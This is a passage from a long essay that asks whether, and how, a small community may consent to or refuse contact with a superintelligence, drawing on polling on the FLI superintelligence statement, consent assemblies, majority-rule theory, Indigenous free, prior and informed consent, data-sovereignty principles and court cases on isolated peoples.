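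The statement is about building a superintelligence, whereas the nurse wants to talk to one that already exists. A person could consistently oppose building it but want its medical advice, or be glad it exists but not want a link next door. The second condition would still play the same role for contact, allowing the public to refuse a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it would be safe.

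The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how to measure its agreement, or how much would be enough. Its supporters have filled in these details differently. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, restates the condition as "widespread public consent" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). Consent is more demanding than buy-in, because people give it by some act or procedure, while buy-in might be only a favourable attitude. Another signatory, writing in *The perpetual technological cage*, wants a global consensus because the whole world would share the risks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how a prohibition could work under an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members.

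*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a defence of the statement by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, records some early objections. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, complained that any concrete version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", and worried that enforcing it worldwide would require an organisation with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of calling for a ban, but it works less well for the buy-in condition, which determines when the ban ends. If nobody can check whether the public has agreed, the ban might last for ever, or a government could declare it over whenever that was convenient. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two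 conditions.

### What the polls measured

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included examples and mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics expect extreme risks.

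Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (2025) reports a poll on how such AI should be developed. In it, 30% of respondents said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The pollsters combined these two groups as "not bought in" (64%), and classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as bought in.

The institute's leaders made bolder claims than these figures support. In Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", so he seems to have counted everyone else as opposing a race, including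 people who were unsure. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the same release that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK" and said the institute had asked, but its survey covered only Americans.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge of current AI, which bears on whether consent is informed. Among those who scored high, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The high scorers were also older and better educated, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap, but the figures make it hard to dismiss the opposition as ignorance.

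Polls from 2026 found similar unease. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette ran that survey too, but with a different question and sample, so the lower figure isn't evidence that opposition had fallen. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

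Support for a policy can depend on which alternatives voters are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. These answers are consistent, since most people seem to rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But someone claiming public support for a ban could cite the 63%, and an opponent could cite the 21%. Similarly, a ballot in the settlement that offered only "closed" or "fully open" might produce a large majority for closing even if most residents would have preferred a supervised terminal.

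Polls also do not show whom people would trust to act on the answer. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers interpreted as having no opinion. Yet 78% of respondents rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at six or higher on a ten-point scale.

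### Consent assemblies

A poll records what people think before they have had much time to consider the question. Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies instead, in which a randomly chosen group studies a request and answers on behalf of everyone. They designed these assemblies for decisions about personal data, to replace the notices that web users click without reading. They adapted the model from citizens' assemblies, which governments have used to debate subjects such as abortion and climate policy.

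Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. A lottery then picks 30 to 200 of the volunteers to form a group that resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and income. People with a personal or professional interest in the matter can't serve, which would rule out the nurse. A settlement of 1,000 adults could invite everyone and seat perhaps 50.

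The members then learn about the proposal from companies, regulators, lawyers and independent experts, and question them. After that they deliberate with a neutral facilitator, partly in small groups so that shy members speak. They can accept the proposal, accept it with conditions, or reject it, in which case the applicant may return with a new one. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. If the technology or the law changes, new members meet to decide again.

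An assembly's main advantage over a yes-or-no vote is that it can attach conditions to its consent. In one of the paper's two imagined cases, an assembly lets websites use visitors' data to make pages more accessible but not to run advertising experiments. In the other, members refuse to let a start-up train image-generating AI on pictures that people uploaded before such systems existed, because the uploaders couldn't have foreseen that use. The settlement's assembly could let the nurse ask about her patients' illnesses for a year, forbid questions about altering microbes, and require her to leave out names.

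Kyi and colleagues concede three drawbacks. The group's choice may crowd out the individual's, assemblies take time, and companies may try to manipulate them. They suggest protecting individual choice by letting people opt out. That may work for data, since a company can often leave out one person's records, but declining a link would not let the nurse's neighbour opt out of an epidemic. To save time, they suggest online meetings with AI moderators, but it would be odd to decide whether to deal with a superintelligence that way.

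The third drawback is more serious here. An applicant may send representatives to make its case, and the paper cites research suggesting that assembly members can see through companies' attempts to manipulate them. If the settlement followed the design literally, the superintelligence would address the assembly, so the members would have contact with it before anyone had consented. The nurse could speak for it instead, but then the members would learn only what she knows.

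Kyi and colleagues call their paper theoretical. An outside expert reviewed their imagined cases, but they did not run an assembly to test the design. They cite a study of real citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of the proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. Those assemblies mostly advised governments, which could ignore them, and members may find it easier to agree on advice than on a decision that binds their neighbours.

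### Whether losing a vote counts as consent

Suppose the settlement votes 600 to 400 to allow links. It seems strange to tell the 400 who voted no that they have consented, and the democratic answer has to include a reason why the result binds them.

John Locke gave the classic argument for majority rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Individuals who agree to form a single community thereby agree to let the majority decide for it, because otherwise the community could hardly act. Most people never expressly make such an agreement, but Locke argued that they consent tacitly by using a government's territory, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway. On this account, the 400 agreed to accept the vote by living in the settlement.

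A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepts that silence can express consent, but only under strict conditions. In his example, a chairman moves next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The people in the room have consented because they knew he was asking, had time to object, and could have done so easily and without suffering much for it. Merely living in a country meets none of these conditions. Most people have never heard that staying counts as consent, nobody tells them when the time for objecting is over, and they can refuse only by giving up their home and work.

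Taking part in a vote on contact doesn't amount to consenting to it. In later work, Simmons imagines condemned prisoners who vote for a firing squad over lethal injection. They have expressed a preference between the two but haven't consented to execution. A resident who votes for a supervised terminal because she fears private links may likewise want no contact at all.

A new settlement could come closer to real consent than most states do. Its founders could sign an agreement to accept majority decisions about contact, and the settlement could give everyone a deadline for objecting and help objectors move away. But the founders' children will not have signed the agreement, and if a superintelligence controls most of the surrounding territory, objectors may have nowhere to go to avoid it.

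Many defenders of democracy therefore give up the claim that losers consent. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democratic authority rests on equal standing. People who share a territory have to live under common arrangements, and they disagree about which ones are just. They are all fallible and tend to favour arrangements that suit people like themselves. An equal vote settles the matter in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals. If the 400 ignored the result, they would act as though their judgement counted for more than that of the 600.

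Equal standing can explain why the 400 should accept the result, but it doesn't make their refusal count as consent. If a link later harms one of them, then unlike the nurse, she won't have agreed to the risk. A settlement that relies on this argument therefore has more reason to compensate the people who were outvoted.

The argument also limits what a majority may do. Christiano denies that a majority has authority to take away anyone's vote or basic liberties, since its authority depends on treating people as equals. He also thinks that authority weakens when the same minority loses every time. On this view, the settlement could stop the nurse from importing a method that might produce a pathogen, because everyone there shares the danger, but it could not stop her from campaigning for contact. A ban on listening to the superintelligence is harder to judge, because listening is part of freedom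 of expression but is also how she would learn the method.

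## The case for collective consent on Indigenous models

The settlement's vote on contact counts each resident individually. Indigenous peoples have developed another kind of collective consent, in which the right to agree or refuse belongs to the people as a whole and its own institutions exercise it. A people might hold a referendum, or leave the decision to a council or to elders who talk until nobody objects. On this model, the superintelligence would have to approach the settlement's institutions before dealing with the nurse, and those institutions would choose how to decide.

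The usual standard is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which requires outsiders to seek Indigenous peoples' consent, without pressure and with full information, before taking measures that affect them. It appears in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations proclaimed in 2007 as "a standard of achievement", not a binding treaty. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples through the peoples' own representative institutions to obtain their consent before adopting laws or measures that may affect them. Article 32 applies a similar rule to projects on their lands.

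### What each word of FPIC requires

The fullest official explanation is the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). Consent is free if nobody has intimidated, coerced or manipulated the people, and if they choose their own representatives and help to design the consultation. It is prior if the applicant comes to them at the design stage, before anyone has settled the important details, and leaves them enough time to decide in their own way. It is informed if they have learnt, in a language they understand, about the project's size, pace and reversibility, the reasons for it and the harm it could do. Consent must be explicit, so silence doesn't count. Agreement to one phase doesn't cover the next, and the parties have to provide for review and renewal.

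The settlement would therefore hear about the nurse's link while it could still propose a supervised terminal instead. If it agreed to a year of medical questions, the superintelligence would have to ask again before giving advice on farming.

Individual members cannot hold or exercise this right. The UN Expert Mechanism argues that dividing it among individuals would frustrate its purpose, and American history supports this argument. From 1887 the US government split many reservations into individually owned parcels, and by 1934 Indigenous landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million. The government disposed of much of the lost land as "surplus", but individual owners also sold millions of acres. A people can lose its territory even if every seller is willing, just as the settlement's farmers could all end up with links that many never wanted.

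It can be hard to tell who speaks for a people, especially where colonial rule has weakened or replaced their institutions. An applicant who gets a signature from the wrong council may not have the people's consent. If members disagree, the UN Expert Mechanism leaves the people to settle the matter under their own laws.

FPIC was written for proposals from states and companies, whereas the nurse belongs to the settlement. FPIC would require the superintelligence not to deal with her until the settlement agreed. It doesn't cover whether the settlement may punish her for trying, which is a question about the settlement's own laws.

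### Whether a refusal is a veto

The Declaration is ambiguous about whether states must always obtain consent. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without it. But Articles 19 and 32 require states only to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which could mean that an honest attempt is enough.

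Governments have often preferred the weaker reading. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration in 2007, though each later endorsed it. In its 2010 endorsement, the United States said it understood FPIC to call for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. Defenders argue that a few thousand people shouldn't be able to stop a power line or a mine that millions need, when no other citizens have that power. They can also point to Article 46, which allows limits on the Declaration's rights.

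Proponents reply that a people who can only say yes have merely been told about a decision. The Declaration already uses "consult", so "consent" must add something. The UN Expert Mechanism holds that Indigenous peoples have a right to influence the outcome, not merely to have their views heard. It dislikes the word "veto" because it thinks arguments about vetoes undermine the legitimacy of FPIC, but it says that a project with a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or lands requires their consent. A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and has to prove that its action was necessary and proportionate, and commercial profit is not a sufficient reason.

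Courts have taken a similar middle course. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada required others to get a people's consent before using land to which it has title. The government can override a refusal only if it has consulted the people properly, has a compelling purpose, and does not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent if a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on its land or endanger its existence.

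A refusal under FPIC is thus stronger than an objection at a public hearing but weaker than a householder's right to keep a stranger out. This compromise depends on a court that can judge whether the reasons for overriding a refusal are good enough. If no court had authority over both the settlement and the superintelligence, either the settlement's refusal would be final or the superintelligence would judge its own case for ignoring it. Someone who rejects vetoes within a state could therefore consistently support one for the settlement.

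### OCAP, CARE and the two-permission rule

The nurse wants to describe her patients to the superintelligence, so part of her request is about data. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. First Nations in Canada developed one version of it, known as OCAP, in the late 1990s while running their own health survey. The letters stand for four principles:

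- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information.
- **Control:** the community may direct every stage of research about it, from the first plan to the storage of results.
- **Access:** it can see and use data about itself, wherever someone else holds them, and decide who else may.
- **Possession:** it physically holds the data, so that it can enforce the other three.

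Possession matters because a right to control data is hard to enforce against someone who already has a copy. If the records were kept on the clinic's own computer, the settlement could enforce a refusal by leaving the computer unplugged. Once the nurse had sent the records to the superintelligence, the settlement could only ask it to delete them.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. Supporters of open science already wanted data to be easy to find and reuse, and the alliance added questions about who benefits and who decides. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, and authority to control means that they govern it. Responsibility means that users must show how their work supports a people's self-determination. Ethics means that the people's rights and wellbeing should be the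 main concern throughout, including in later uses.

CARE's principle of authority to control recognises both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in the collection and use of data. The Expert Mechanism denies that individuals can exercise FPIC, but the two positions are compatible in practice if each permission covers a different interest. For example, a blood sample comes from one person's body, so only she can agree to give it. But it also contains information about her relatives and her people's ancestry, and she can't consent to the use of that information on everyone's behalf. A project may therefore need permission from both the donor and her people's council, and neither can give the other's.

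Picuris Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, used this arrangement when its members decided to study their own population history through DNA. *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* describes two years of consultation and a signed agreement before any ancient remains went to a laboratory in Copenhagen. The tribal council reviewed and approved the study. Community members then collected saliva from volunteers after a tribal liaison explained the consent form in English and Northern Tiwa.

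The two-permission rule can be slow. *Diné traditional medicine use and wellbeing among navajo adults* (Diné is the Navajo people's own name) reports a survey of traditional medicine use during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey had approval from two regional councils, 16 local chapters, an association of traditional healers, the Navajo research board and a university, as well as from every participant. The research board then took eight months to approve the manuscript. A patient with weeks to live could not wait that long, so a settlement with the rule would need to decide some kinds of question in advance.

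*CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 communiqué from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, calls CARE a minimum standard and asks researchers to put locally designed principles first where they exist. That keeps researchers answerable to the particular people whose data they use. Communities without their own rules can use CARE as a starting point, and it applies to old collections as well as new ones. A superintelligence that followed this advice could not apply a single consent policy, however fair, to every settlement on its border. It would have to learn each settlement's rules and follow them even where it thought its own were better.

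### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai Tribe, which lives at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, asked the anthropologist John Martin to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin had worked with the tribe since 1963. He brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist at Arizona State University, for what he called a "diabetes-centered project". According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested but didn't rule it out, and she almost immediately began preparing a grant application for it.

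Between 1990 and 1992, the researchers took blood from more than 200 people, though *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the number at about 400. The donors signed a form that allowed research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but they believed their blood was for diabetes research. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* notes that the tribal council had also authorised research on diabetes.

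By November 1991, Markow had reported that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain who had diabetes. The diabetes project ended, but researchers at several institutions kept using the samples. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding, and ancient migration from Asia to North America. The Havasupai believe that they originated in the Grand Canyon. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explains that this origin underlies their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

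In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had got the donors' permission. He gave an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. The tribe and 52 of its members brought separate lawsuits, and the members' lawyers wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic. A trial court dismissed both cases because the claimants had not explained how they arrived at the sums they demanded. The Arizona Court of Appeals revived the cases in 2008, ruling only on that procedural point.

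The parties settled in April 2010, so no court decided whether the consent was valid. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology, the return of the blood samples to the tribe, scholarships, and joint work towards a clinic and a high school. The regents also paid $700,000 to 41 individual plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). An equal split would give each about $17,000.

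An individualist can explain much of what went wrong without mentioning collective rights. The donors' own consent was defective because the form didn't match what they thought they were agreeing to. *Why the Navajo Nation Banned Genetic Research* reports that Markow maintained she had obtained informed consent, but the form's broad wording is a poor defence if nobody explained it.

Better consent forms would have solved only part of the problem. Even if all 200 donors had read about the migration study and gladly signed, a finding about the origins of the Havasupai, or about inbreeding among them, would have concerned the whole tribe, which had about 650 members in 2010. Members who gave no blood could not withdraw from it. Barocas and Levy's point about inference from similar people applies here, and individual signatures, however many, cannot authorise this exposure for those who did not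 sign.

Defenders of collective permission should admit that it can keep people from learning about themselves. A Havasupai woman who is curious about her ancestors may want the migration study, and its conclusions may be true. If her council can stop researchers from studying her blood because of what they might find, it can deny her that knowledge, which is what Mill feared from censors. The Picuris example makes the conflict look less severe, since the tribe chose to have its history studied and its members could volunteer, but a council with that authority could also have refused the research.

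### The Navajo moratorium

The Navajo Nation has refused genetic research on its territory since 2002. Its leaders meant the moratorium to last only until the Nation had amended its research code. Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, list distrust, past exploitation, limited expertise and the lack of a genetics policy among the reasons for it. In 2017, Navajo leaders, researchers and medicine men discussed lifting the moratorium, and the following year a committee of the Navajo Nation Council set up a group to write a genetics policy.

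The group surveyed Navajo opinion, held conferences and trained people to explain genetics to others. The Navajo Nation Council's bill *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024) re-established the group with 14 voting seats, one of them for a medicine person or spiritual adviser. The bill also recognised a policy statement under which the Nation keeps ownership of the results of genetic research on Navajo people, plants and animals, and decides when to share the data. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the Nation adopted the statement in 2024.

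The statement did not end the moratorium, which appears to remain in force after 24 years. The group's mandate runs until the Nation amends its code and lifts the ban, and in February 2026 it still had draft policy documents to review, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026). It had another meeting scheduled for May.

The delay has disadvantaged some people. In an interview with KNAU (2021), a researcher who studies how genes affect people's responses to medicines said that she does this work with other tribes but can't do it with the Navajo Nation. Such research could help doctors choose the right drug and dose. The nurse would recognise the position of a Navajo patient who wants that help. However, a people can end a moratorium at any time but cannot take back genetic data that others have copied and published. If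 the settlement thinks contact might be similarly hard to reverse, it has a reason to refuse at first and to write down what would have to change before it reconsiders.

### Māori speech and tribal AI policies

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster belonging to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has applied data sovereignty to AI since 2018. It asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading phrases. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* (2022) that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori.

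Te Hiku refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. It wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after a Māori idea of guardianship, which lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and return the benefits to Māori. Each speaker had agreed to be recorded, and Te Hiku decides what anyone may do with the collection, so the project follows the two-permission rule.

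Te Hiku's refusal protected only the recordings it held. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori, but could not remove the language from the system. The settlement would be in the same position if a superintelligence learnt about it from a neighbouring town.

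Tribal governments in the United States have begun to write their own rules for AI. In *Tribal Nations and AI Governance*, Fitzpatrick (2025) believed that no federally recognised tribe had passed a law regulating AI's risks and benefits as of September 2025, although her survey left out policies. The Cherokee Nation's policy for its own departments lets employees use AI to draft messages and write code, but requires the backing of fluent speakers for any use involving the Cherokee language, according to Indian Gaming's *Cherokee Nation Signs First AI Policy at Employee Tech Summit*.

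In July 2026 the Navajo Nation Council posted a bill, *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026), to adopt an AI policy statement and create a working group. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the committee has since approved both. Andy Nez, the bill's sponsor, said it was meant to protect Diné language, culture and traditions from outsiders who would misuse them.

Most of these rules govern what leaves a community. Hughes (2026), in *AI threat goes beyond just misuse of data*, observes that tribal AI policies mostly deal with intellectual property and privacy, while some experts warn about AI escaping human control. In the settlement, such rules would cover the patients' records but not the ideas, technologies and competitive pressure that contact brings in. An interviewee in ASU News' *Tribal nations put sovereignty at the center of future with AI* (2025) addresses what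 enters a community, saying sovereignty may lead some nations to use AI to revive languages and others to declare a moratorium or reject AI tools completely.

### The Saami Council and a balloon over Sweden

A people's control over its land and data doesn't obviously extend to an act that would affect the whole world. Harvard University's SCoPEx project raised this problem in 2021. Its scientists planned a balloon flight from Kiruna, in the Saami homeland in northern Sweden, as part of their research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The flight would only test equipment, but a later one might release up to two kilograms of mineral dust.

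In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that the organisers cancel the flight. They complained that the project had arranged it without talking to the Saami people, the Swedish government or the Swedish public. They also said that such research had implications for the whole world and should not advance without full global consensus. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released anything. The objection stopped the Swedish flight, but how much it contributed to the end of the project is less clear.

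The letter made two claims on different grounds. The complaint about dialogue fits FPIC well, because the launch would have taken place in the Saami homeland. That complaint is strong even though a test flight would have endangered no one, since FPIC requires people to be involved at the design stage. The demand for global consensus is closer to the all-affected principle and would apply equally if the balloon had been launched from Texas.

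FPIC may still have some force outside a people's territory. The UN Expert Mechanism notes that mining there may require the people's consent, depending on the likely effects, and that a measure can "affect" a people even if it also affects everyone else. The test is whether it affects their survival, dignity or wellbeing, perhaps in ways that others don't experience. Full-scale geoengineering could meet that test for Saami reindeer herders if it changed the winter snow.

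But it could meet the same test for thousands of other peoples, and they might disagree. Islanders whose land is disappearing under the sea might want the cooling that the herders reject. If each people's refusal were binding, one people could decide for all the others, as a single resident could under the veto rule for individuals. Both peoples have the same right to self-determination, so that right can't be the reason to prefer one people's answer. The more defensible position is that a people may refuse the use of its own land and its own participation, and that when the effects are global, it is entitled to a say and to protection from special harm. The settlement could therefore keep a terminal off its territory, but this right alone would not let it forbid contact in the next town.

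### Procedure without the authority

The settlement also has to ask whether it may use a model that other people developed for their own situation. The UN Expert Mechanism grounds FPIC in peoples' right to self-determination and in the right to be free from racial discrimination. It connects the second ground with doctrines of conquest that treated Indigenous peoples as too inferior to own land. An ordinary town usually has only the powers its state has granted, and nobody dispossessed its residents as a people. The users of an AI service have even less in common, since they share a contract but no territory, laws or institution that could answer on their behalf.

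The procedure is still worth copying, whatever a group's history. It is good practice to ask early, explain whether a project is reversible, pay for independent advice and ask again at each phase. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance notes interest in using CARE beyond Indigenous contexts, citing work on genetic research among Europe's Roma and on data about vulnerable communities in wartime. A town could also adopt the two-permission rule, with the council deciding whether a terminal may open and each adult deciding whether to use it.

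Consultation has limited value if a company can record a user group's objections at every stage and carry on. The group would need some power to refuse, and that power would have to come from something other than FPIC, such as a contract, a planning law or a vote. Such power is difficult to secure even for Indigenous people who live away from tribal lands. Participants in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* recommended written agreements that would let urban organisations or community advisory boards oversee research where no tribal government has jurisdiction. They wanted to base those agreements on treaty rights, which most groups do not have.

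There are two good reasons not to let a town claim the authority itself. First, collective rights help protect Indigenous peoples from forced assimilation, which gives their institutions a reason to control outsiders' access to members. A town majority that made the same claim would gain power over the nurse without facing that threat, and it should have to defend its power with arguments about harm or democracy instead. Second, if every neighbourhood and customer forum claimed FPIC, governments that already prefer to interpret it as consultation would find it easier to treat a people as one more interest group.

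The invented settlement is an intermediate case. It makes its own laws, and international law gives "all peoples" the right of self-determination, but it's unclear whether a thousand adults who happen to live together are a people. Much would depend on how the border came about. If the superintelligence had taken the land where the residents' families used to live and left them the rest, their situation would be closer to dispossession than an ordinary town's. If the founders had bought the land last year, they would have institutions but no such history, and their right to refuse the nurse would depend on what she agreed to when she joined.

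## The case for no contact unless the community begins it

Anyone who seeks free, prior and informed consent has to ask a people and wait for their answer. If the people lives in isolation, asking is itself contact. The messenger may bring a disease to which nobody there is immune, and even a healthy messenger would end the isolation by arriving.

The no-contact principle deals with this by forbidding outsiders to ask for consent. They must treat a people's isolation as a refusal for as long as it lasts. Under this principle, the superintelligence could not send the settlement messages, envoys or offers, and would have to wait for the settlement to approach it.

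### How isolation counts as an answer

*Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* was the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' first judgment on peoples in isolation. The court decided the case in September 2024 and published the judgment in March 2025.

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live by hunting, fishing and gathering in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They avoid outsiders, including neighbouring communities of the Waorani, the larger people they belong to. In 1999 Ecuador closed part of the forest to extractive industries to protect the two groups, but it didn't set the boundaries until 2007. Illegal loggers kept coming in, and oil companies worked close to the protected zone. Attackers killed members of the isolated groups in 2003, 2006 and 2013. The court held Ecuador responsible for violating many rights, including collective property and self-determination.

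Two months earlier, in a case about the U'wa people of Colombia, the court had held that if a people refuses a state's good-faith offer of consultation, the state must treat the refusal as disagreement. Ecuador could not make such an offer to isolated peoples because, the court reasoned, they have no forum in which to express consent, so nobody can require ordinary consultation with them. Instead, in every project or decision that might affect them, the state must respect their decision to stay isolated, take precautions against contact, and keep its measures proportionate to the likely effect on their way of life.

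This reasoning works only if the people has chosen isolation. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brought the case, looks at whether the people openly rejects outsiders on its land and whether it keeps away from other peoples. United Nations guidelines from 2012, on which the court relied, add that a people's wish or need for contact may change over time. The refusal is therefore never final, although outsiders are not allowed to ask whether it still holds.

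The court also held that a state keeps all its duties towards isolated people and may not neglect them. The guidelines let the state monitor them from a distance. Since isolated people cannot go to court, the state must allow others to sue on their behalf. These representatives can never consult their clients, so the court fixed their position in advance by ruling that, for a people in isolation, consent means respect for the isolation. Indigenous and civil society organisations took the same view in Cultural Survival's *Jakarta Declaration* (2026), which interprets FPIC for isolated peoples as a rule of non-intervention.

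A democratic vote may protect an isolated people, but it gives them no say. In August 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to leave the oil in the ground in one block near the zone, and the court ordered Ecuador to carry out the result. The Tagaeri and Taromenane benefited but took no part in the vote, and the majority could have chosen drilling instead. The court's ruling allows exceptions to the ban on entering or exploiting their land only to protect them better or to deal with an emergency.

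### Precaution and the dissents

The court used precaution to mean preventing serious or irreversible harm before science has established that the harm will occur. In this case the harm was contact itself. Ecuador had declared drilling in two oil blocks to be in the national interest without considering reported sightings of isolated people there, and the court found that the state had failed to take adequate precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025) describes this as a bold step, because courts had mostly used precaution to help interpret other duties, not as a duty in its own right.

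Three of the seven judges dissented in part. Hernández López (2024), in *Voto parcialmente disidente de Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, objected mainly that the majority had inferred harm to the isolated groups from the experience of neighbouring peoples, although no anthropological study showed that they lived alike and some of the neighbours were the groups' enemies. She also thought the majority had in effect banned roads outside the buffer zone merely because they were close to it.

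Judge Humberto Sierra Porto argued that the majority had condemned Ecuador for harms that had not happened. He wrote that such precaution, taken to its limit, would forbid oil work anywhere in the country that isolated people might one day appear. He wanted the court to weigh each activity separately and to consider the other Indigenous peoples and farmers with interests in the land. He also argued that nobody had drilled in the two blocks, which is hard to reconcile with a note in Hernández López's dissent listing 26 incidents there between 2016 and 2020, including oil spills. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg held that precaution belongs to environmental and health law and gives no basis for finding a violation of property or self-determination.

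The majority faulted Ecuador for not preventing the 2013 attack with measures suited to the cultures involved. Sierra Porto replied that a state can hardly make peace between two communities if it may not contact one of them. But the majority was mainly concerned with the attackers, whom officials could have talked to.

Neither he nor Hernández López rejected the no-contact principle, but they disagreed with the majority about how much everyone else must give up to make accidental contact unlikely. The same disagreement would arise if the settlement asked the superintelligence to keep its machines several miles from the border.

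### Two sisters who could not go back

The 2013 attack was revenge for the deaths of an elderly Waorani couple, whom Taromenane people had killed with spears in early March. At the end of the month the couple's relatives attacked an isolated group, killed between 30 and 50 people and carried off two sisters, aged about six and two, whom the court calls C. and D.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the girls could not return, because that would have endangered both them and the group that took them in. They had lost their isolation for good. This conclusion was hard because a Waorani council had recommended giving C. back to her family, and in her first days of captivity she had cried and said that her grandmother and uncle would come for her.

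Ecuador therefore owed the girls protection and a hearing in the society they now lived in. But it left both with families linked to the attackers. That November, police flew C. to a hospital without explaining the journey in a way she could understand, and she spent three days there with no Waorani company. Officials then moved her to another community for what they said would be 30 days, but she stayed permanently, though no one had expressly decided that she should. D. stayed behind, and one of the attackers adopted her.

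Officials never took account of what either girl wanted. The court accepted that D. was only two, but officials could have asked her later about her foster family and about seeing her sister. C. was already old enough to give an opinion. The court ordered Ecuador to ask C. whether she wanted to stay in a witness-protection programme, and to help the sisters build a relationship if both agreed.

A people's isolation can be a reason for outsiders not to approach, but it doesn't settle what they should do with a six-year-old who is already among them. Once contact has happened, what to do next depends partly on what that person wants. If a resident of the settlement came into contact by accident, the settlement's refusal would still protect her neighbours, but somebody would have to ask her what should happen next.

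### The man who had lost his fire

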